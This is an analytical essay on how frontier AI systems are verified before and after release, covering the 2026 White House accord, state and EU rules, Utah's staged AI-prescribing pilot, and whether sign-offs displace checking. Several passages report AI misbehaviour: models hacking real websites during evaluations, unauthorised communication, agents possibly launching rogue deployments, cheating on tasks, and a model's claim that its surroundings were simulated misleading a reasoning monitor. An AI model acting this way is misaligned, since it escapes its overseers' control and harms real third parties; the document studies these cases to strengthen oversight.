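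On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The external auditor or evaluator therefore assesses the company's controls and does not decide whether a particular model is ready.

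Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

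The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its auditor could start a month before the company must have any minimum standards to audit against. A bad finding would go to the board committee, but the accord doesn't require the company to fix the problem before a release. The finding's effect would depend on the committee's existing powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can already halt a release.

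The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that it was also considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action.

### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test models directly. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the body's experts would test for cyber, biological and deception risks, and that most of its board members would be independent. Developers would at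 first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) uses the body's reported name and notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Federal oversight matters because a failed test could keep a model off the market only in the compulsory stage, which would presumably need government backing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

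CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports two objections to the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Licensing by a public body would partly address both objections.

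### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires them to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and they must disclose in a report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow.

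*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says the law lets companies design their own risk management but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. It adds that California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

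In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

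OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the older framework. The Midas Project answers that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's July incident had shown most clearly.

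Anyone can easily confirm from public documents that the tiers are missing. It is up to the attorney general and the courts to decide whether their absence breaks the law. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately or never assigned them. An auditor with access to the company's records could quickly find out, so the case is a fairly good argument for audits even if OpenAI turns out to have complied.

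New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks and reports and doesn't require an audit either. Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require one. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 to assess whether they have substantially complied with the act. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

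The Illinois auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report that explains any material departures from the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but the audit is not a condition of release.

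An Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. A developer could follow a weak framework, get a clean report, and still release a dangerous model. But the audit could expose a developer that approves models in ways its framework forbids.

The European Union's rules come closer to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators can't veto a release, but the act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model.

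The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to use a licensed verifier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and pending in committee. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and says that these developers would have to use a verifier at least every six months. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the verifier would assess whether a developer's frameworks, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That is harder to assess than whether a company followed its own rules.

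The bill's civil penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold. A June draft had a more direct remedy, which let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

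| Scheme | What outsiders verify | Who does it | What a bad finding can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Models, up to 30 days before release | Federal government | No power to stop a release |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Whether a company's controls work | External auditor | Goes to a board committee |
| Standards body (proposed) | Dangerous capabilities before release | The body's experts | Blocks US deployment, but only in a later compulsory stage |
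| California SB 53 | No required minimum | Third parties the developer chooses | Fines for breaking the law |
| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | Third parties the developer chooses | Fines for breaking the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance, from 2028 | Independent auditor | Publication; fines for breaking the law |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Independent evaluators | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
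| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Whether risk management is adequate | Licensed verifier | Daily fines for violations; the June draft let a court block a release |

### Objections and replies

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, $600,000 is 0.12% of a year's revenue, though staff time would add to the cost. If audits stay voluntary, careful developers bear costs that careless ones avoid, which is one of the better arguments for requiring them.

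Developers also worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or dangerous findings. Supporters of outside audits usually reply that auditors can work on company premises, on monitored devices and under confidentiality agreements, as they already do in other industries. Illinois also lets a developer restrict copying and even note-taking. Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets evaluators run tests while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

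The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, today's evaluators often share social networks and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They may therefore make the same mistakes as the developer, so a second sign-off would add less assurance than it seems to. Supporters reply that requiring audits creates demand for auditors, and that the 2028 start in Illinois leaves time to train them. If the supply of auditors doesn't grow fast enough, compulsory audits could become a formality, which Brundage and colleagues also fear.

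Some critics also worry about who decides what the tests look for. Hatheway objects to reviews designed with the companies under review or run by intelligence agencies, because these would focus on national security and neglect matters such as privacy. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway would prefer a network of university and nonprofit institutes with stable public and philanthropic funding. Kalkar and colleagues similarly criticize laws that cover only catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

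Government testers could also abuse their position. Before the June order appeared, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* quotes Jain's objection to an "opaque" procedure. Publishing the criteria and requiring a court to approve any ban would reduce this danger, so the June draft bill's reliance on courts looks better than a power officials could use alone.

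The hardest objection to answer is that reviews would delay releases. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned Trump that the June order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The government first drafted a review period of up to 90 days, companies pushed for 14, and the final order allows 30. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the order but argued that the government must be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

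Thirty days is long enough for a short level 1 audit, but a level 2 audit takes months. Getting level 2 assurance before release requires either a longer wait or auditors working in the company well before the model is finished. Illinois avoids the delay with annual audits, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company approved it.

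## The case for checking after release instead of trusting one verdict

Approval from a developer or an outside auditor applies to the model as it was when they examined it. Some people therefore think that a release should not depend on a single verdict, however careful or independent, and that systems should be checked throughout their lives. They point out that companies use powerful models internally before releasing them, that systems and their settings change after approval, and that tests often predict real use poorly.

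### Danger before release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and that a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent this. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who use them. Before an AI model is released, however, someone could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

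The Hugging Face incident eighteen months later fits the argument well, because a check at public release would not have stopped it.

METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff start using a model widely. It also wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid training models that their safeguards can't handle. In the meantime, it wants them to guard the weights, monitor internal use and disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models. OpenAI's rule that a model needs a safety review before internal use partly meets these recommendations.

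According to the essay, tests before release are probably necessary but insufficient. Its argument is also compatible with outside checks. An auditor could catch these problems by working inside the company all year, but probably not by arriving 30 days before launch.

### Approvals that go out of date

A system can also stop being ready after a sound approval. Kalkar and colleagues would require a new assessment when a developer updates a model or a company changes the software around it. Their verification record would list the data and outside tools that affect the system's results, the people who use the system, and the decisions reserved for humans.

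In the invented example of the 1,000 systems, a system that had passed the direct check had about a 97% chance of being ready. Suppose its owner then changes something every month, and each change has a 2% chance of making a ready system unready. If nobody checks again, the chance that it is still ready after a year is about 76%, which is lower than the 80% before anyone had examined it. A perfect check before release would raise the figure only to about 78%. At that rate of change, spending money on repeating the check would do more good than spending it on perfecting the first one.

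Kalkar and colleagues identify four points at which someone could verify a system: just before a model is released, when a company builds a product on it, when a customer deploys that product in a particular setting, and once people are using it. They want verification to continue through the last stage and draw on reports of incidents and real-world use.

### Tests and real use

Even if nothing changes, a test may not show how a system will behave once people depend on it. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who argue that safety depends on how people, organisations and software interact, so nobody can infer it from a model's performance alone.

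According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR put little weight on "propensity benchmarks", standard tests of what a model tends to do, when it assessed whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cases where models cheated on difficult tasks. To assess what agents could do, however, it used benchmarks, along with research on how benchmark results carry over to real work.

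The case against tests is stronger for some questions than for others. Measurements of the same system before and after release would make it more convincing, because without them it's hard to know how much the results usually differ.

### Assessing a company at intervals

If danger can come from any model a company is running, there is good reason to assess the company regularly instead of waiting for each launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to do this with AI developers and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. The first of these, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), appeared in May 2026.

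Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each also provided non-public information about what its models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the company used and monitored AI internally.

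METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented.

The report examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. Assessing a single model at launch could not have answered this question, because the answer depends on what the company does to detect and stop its agents.

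The process also had some serious gaps, which METR describes. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected these choices.

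A periodic assessment also goes out of date. The report came out about two months after the assessment period ended, and METR expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Between the two assessments, a company could train a much stronger model and start using it. METR has also continued to evaluate individual models before release, and lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

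Monitoring and incident reports are meant to cover the time between assessments. A developer watches how its systems behave and tells a regulator or other companies when something goes wrong, as some state laws on frontier AI now require for serious incidents. This can only work if someone notices the incident, and Anthropic at first missed the three incidents in which its models hacked real websites.

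### A staged release in Utah

In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of users or close human supervision and relaxes the limits only if the results are good enough. For example, Utah began a staged release on 5 October 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription.

The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles. It uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose a treatment, then sends a prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The pilot is open to adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes, among others, patients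 who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months without declaring the system ready, and it states that this is not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla can't imply an endorsement in its advertising or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. All parties must approve in writing any change to the agreed methods or safety measures, which partly addresses the worry that a system will drift from what people approved.

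Physicians check the AI's work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews them afterwards in weekly batches. After that, HealthDay reports, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet performance requirements as well as reach a set number of patients. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a case in which it should pass an ineligible patient to a physician. The state must then approve the reduction in oversight. A staged release therefore still has sign-offs, but whoever signs has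 seen results from real patients.

Most of those results come from the company. Cybernews reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and report how often the AI and the physicians agree. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that Nolla submits monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Some of the checking is independent. The agreement allows Nolla to share anonymised patient data with state-vetted outside auditors, and a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the prescription reviews. The board had protested that nobody consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions.

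### How much 100 patients can show

Suppose that physicians review the first 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes could easily get through 100 cases without one. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

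For 100 cases, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, the physicians would have had at least a 95% chance of finding an error. Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases approximates this bound, which gives 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. The table assumes one prescription per patient.

| Patients | Review by physicians | 95% upper bound if they find no serious errors |
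|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Every prescription, after it goes out | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| 501 onwards | At least 10%, monthly | About 0.5% after 1,500 patients |

Even with a perfect record when it starts sending prescriptions by itself, the AI could still make a serious error in one patient out of 33. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500 cases.

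The 0.6% figure also holds only if physicians review the later cases as thoroughly as the first 100. If they caught only half of the serious errors among the next 400, the bound after 500 patients would be about 1%. Errors would take much longer to find in the last stage. If Nolla treated 1,000 patients a month and made a serious error with one in 1,000, physicians who checked 10% of the prescriptions would take about ten months, on average, to find one, unless a patient complained first.

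The rule about hard stops is even harder to test with so few patients. If only 10 of the first 100 patients were ineligible and the AI caught all 10, the upper bound on the share it misses would be about 26%. The requirement for 95% agreement also leaves a lot of uncertainty, since 95 agreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Agreement with a physician also doesn't show that the treatment worked, and Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients are a better way to find that out.

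Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases contained no serious errors and closely resembled live ones, the upper bound would already be about 0.03%, and another 100 cases would barely lower it. But Fadul called the first 100 patients "really critically important". That makes sense if live patients might differ from the test cases, which is the main reason for releasing a system in stages.

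How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what can go wrong. A 3% bound seems tolerable when the possible harm is dry skin, but not when it is a missed pregnancy. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are mild, such as redness or peeling. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own should meet the same high standards as humans, and doubted that they could.

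The Doctronic pilot has larger stages but covers many more medicines. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no serious errors in those 1,250 patients, the upper bound would fall to about 0.24%. But the system can renew 192 drugs, so if each patient renews one, physicians review an average of only six or seven patients per drug. The overall figure could be low even if the system handled one rarely prescribed drug badly.

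### Harms that nobody can undo

Critics of this approach object that withdrawing a system doesn't always undo the harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Someone who has used a model to work out how to build a weapon will still know how after the developer switches it off. In these cases, monitoring may reveal the problem too late to prevent the harm.

Supporters of staged release reply that a developer could keep the model on its own servers, give access first to a few organisations it trusts, and cut them off if something goes wrong. METR notes that taking a model offline ends the risk of outsiders misusing it through the developer's service. But the weights still exist, so someone could steal them however few people had access.

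Choosing trusted users makes the first stage safer, but it also makes the results less informative. Trusted users rarely try to build weapons, so a few months without incident is weak evidence of what an attacker could do. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer would need about three million uses without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below one in a million, and people would learn of a higher rate from a catastrophe.

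For such harms, most of the evidence has to come from deliberately trying to make the system fail before anyone outside has access. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is when deciding which systems need independent verification. By that standard, an acne app could reasonably start with a hundred closely supervised patients, while a model that might help someone make a biological weapon should undergo a demanding outside check before even trusted users get access.

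## Does a sign-off lead people to stop checking?

A sign-off displaces checking when someone who would have examined a system doesn't because it already has approval. An approval can also be wrong even though everyone checked as hard as they would have without it. Better tests will catch errors of that kind, but if approvals discourage people from checking, adding another approval could make a release less safe.

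Real cases rarely show which of these happened, because nobody can rerun the decision without the sign-off. They can show whether people had reason to doubt the approval, had the means to look further, and treated the approval as a reason not to. Experiments can directly compare decisions made with and without a sign-off, though with much less at stake.

### TSB's confirmation of readiness

The best-documented case comes from banking. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. In April 2018 it moved to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB could not realistically go back once the data had moved, so it needed to know beforehand whether SABIS was ready to run the platform. SABIS itself depended on 85 outside suppliers.

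The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), in which the UK bank regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, shows how TSB answered that question. On 4 April SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready, and three did so by the next day. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca, acknowledging that some tests were unfinished but saying it felt "comfortable" that they would turn up no cause for concern. It mentioned the three confirmations but did not enclose them, and said it expected the fourth to follow.

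All but one of these statements included caveats about tasks or tests the companies had not yet finished. The regulator described them as to some extent statements of good intention or expectation, when TSB needed statements of fact about completed work.

The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board committed the bank to the move and gave up its fallback, a copy of the old Lloyds system. A week later Abarca signed an attestation for the board. The heads of TSB's business functions all signed the same text, but Abarca's version had an extra paragraph about SABIS. In it, Abarca reported SABIS's assurance that it "will have performed" its obligations in time, and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

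Abarca didn't attach SABIS's letter, and the board papers didn't include it, although TSB had stored it in an online data room with other evidence. The directors were relying on Abarca's summary of SABIS's summary of what the suppliers had written. Abarca could have asked SABIS for an updated letter once it had finished the outstanding tests, or asked the suppliers for fresh confirmations, but he did neither. He also didn't find out whether SABIS had critically assessed what the suppliers told it.

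TSB had reason to ask questions in October 2017, when Abarca and other executives reported faults in the services it had already moved to the new platform. That month, a risk report also warned the board that TSB still didn't understand its full exposure to SABIS and the suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed SABIS in light of those faults.

TSB's board later commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May. According to The Independent, the review found that the platform was "neither stable nor complete" when the board approved the move, and called Abarca's readiness assessment "ill-judged". The directors had asked some pertinent questions but missed certain "common sense" ones. Computer Weekly reports that TSB had a right to audit the platform but did not do so, and that it treated SABIS less strictly than it would have an outside supplier.

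The failures began almost as soon as the new platform went live and affected all 550 branches. Up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The bank did not return to normal until December. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, and Abarca later paid £81,620. The Prudential Regulation Authority did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

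On the narrow question of whether SABIS was ready, the letter seems to have displaced further checking. Abarca had the authority and good reason to look further, but he treated the letter as enough. The board in turn relied on his attestation.

But the sign-offs didn't stop all checking at TSB. In its response to Slaughter and May's review, TSB (2019) listed nine dress rehearsals and transition events, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and detailed questioning by the board. It also disputed parts of the review's account. External consultants wrote more than 40 reports on aspects of the project, although the review found that nobody had advised the board independently on the project as a whole.

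It's also doubtful that a better letter would have prevented the outage. One major cause was that some settings differed between TSB's two new data centres, which should have been identical. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank describes how this went unnoticed. TSB had planned to test the digital services with both centres running together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Staff regarded this decision as purely technical. They made it informally, outside the proper committee, and didn't document it.

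The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the original test would probably have found the problem, but asking the suppliers to confirm their readiness again probably would not have. Skipping the test was an error of judgement, and no earlier approval seems to have caused it.

Paperwork did help to hide the error afterwards. The final test report noted that the digital tests had covered only one centre, but the memo about those tests did not flag it. The main go-live document ran to 972 pages. TSB's internal reviewers had qualified some of their conclusions, but apparently nobody raised those limits with the board. A director could have read many assurances without learning that TSB had dropped an important test.

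### Eleven months without a safeguard

In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that these classifiers had not covered one large group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon.

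The cause was a software flag, a setting attached to each request. Anthropic had meant it only for internal use, but it was also active on the contractors' traffic, where it switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, the affected exchanges never reached the people or systems that review suspicious traffic. The classifiers' logs contained only the traffic that the classifiers covered, so anyone looking for the rest would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. A separate record of which traffic each safeguard covered would have exposed the gap sooner.

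Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. The company now acknowledges that the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic checked whether anyone had taken advantage by running Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people typed into the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

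This is fairly reassuring but leaves some doubt. By the same kind of calculation as for the acne app, finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible with about 35 concerning ones in the whole group. The larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Reading a random sample of the conversations it passed would help estimate that number.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of real-world harm, partly because the conversations were mostly short, but it raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sensible, because if one safeguard can be missing for eleven months without anyone noticing, a developer should be less confident that its other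 safeguards are running.

It is harder to say whether the original declaration led anyone to stop checking. Staff may have believed that the classifiers were on everywhere, and so never tested them on each route into the models. Or nobody may have thought about the contractor platforms, and staff would have missed them even without a declaration. The admission about the February report fits the second explanation better. The case is good evidence that a statement about a model's safeguards can be true in general and still be false for some users, but only weak evidence that the declaration displaced checking.

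### The test environment that wasn't sealed

In the three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites, the company also wrongly believed that a safeguard was in place. Anthropic was running cybersecurity evaluations in environments built by an outside partner, with the models' usual cyber safeguards removed, as is standard in such tests. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, and the models were told in their instructions that there was none, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected.

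Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests. So neither a check before each test nor routine monitoring during it was likely to reveal that the environment was open.

In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the earliest incident then known dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

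In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed because its first search didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. It found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which was preparing to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

People clearly relied on something they hadn't verified. But in Anthropic's account they relied on a setting, and the account doesn't mention anyone certifying that the environment was sealed. Anthropic may have expected the partner to have checked, while the partner expected Anthropic to notice any problem, which would be a form of displacement. Casar asked whether anyone had seen unusual traffic and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The answers would help show whether each company left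 the checking to the other.

OpenAI's own incident is easier to classify because the failure came after the check. According to Casar, OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model, its actions and its network traffic during the test. It follows the same rules internally. A check before every run happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it is a good remedy both when people skip checks because of a sign-off and when they forget.

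Anthropic also has some evidence from its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn. By spring 2026 it was producing these faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changes for about a month, rechecked the environments in use and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. Elsewhere, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The number of environments explains much of this, even if no one relied too heavily on an earlier approval.

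An automated checker can also accept a claim instead of checking the evidence. In one of the incidents, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed this incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier reasoning, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a second checker does better if it examines the evidence before reading the first checker's conclusion.

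### Experiments on second checkers

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured how an earlier check affects the way people inspect. They asked 42 participants to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a tool over each part of a board to see it clearly, so the researchers could record how much of the board each participant examined and for how long.

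The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. On the five boards with those defects, people who worked alone found an average of 4.2 defects, and people who worked after the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers suggest that people who followed the robot moved the tool over the boards as thoroughly as those who worked alone but paid less attention to what they saw.

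This makes displacement hard to detect from records. A log of how long a reviewer spent on a document, or which pages they opened, could look the same whether or not they were thinking about it. The participants' own ratings didn't reveal the difference either.

People who worked alone missed 16% of these defects, and people who followed the robot missed 34%. Suppose a first check misses 10 of every 100 defects. A second checker as attentive as the people who worked alone would miss 1.6 of those 10, and one as inattentive as the people who followed the robot would miss 3.4. Without a second check, all 10 would remain. The second check is less valuable when the checker is inattentive, but it is still well worth having unless people cut back the first check because they expect the second to catch what it misses.

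Older experiments on people who share a task had similar results. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared individuals with two-person crews on a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. The crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by trusting the aid too much. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people monitor an automated system either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the system less often and caught fewer of its failures.

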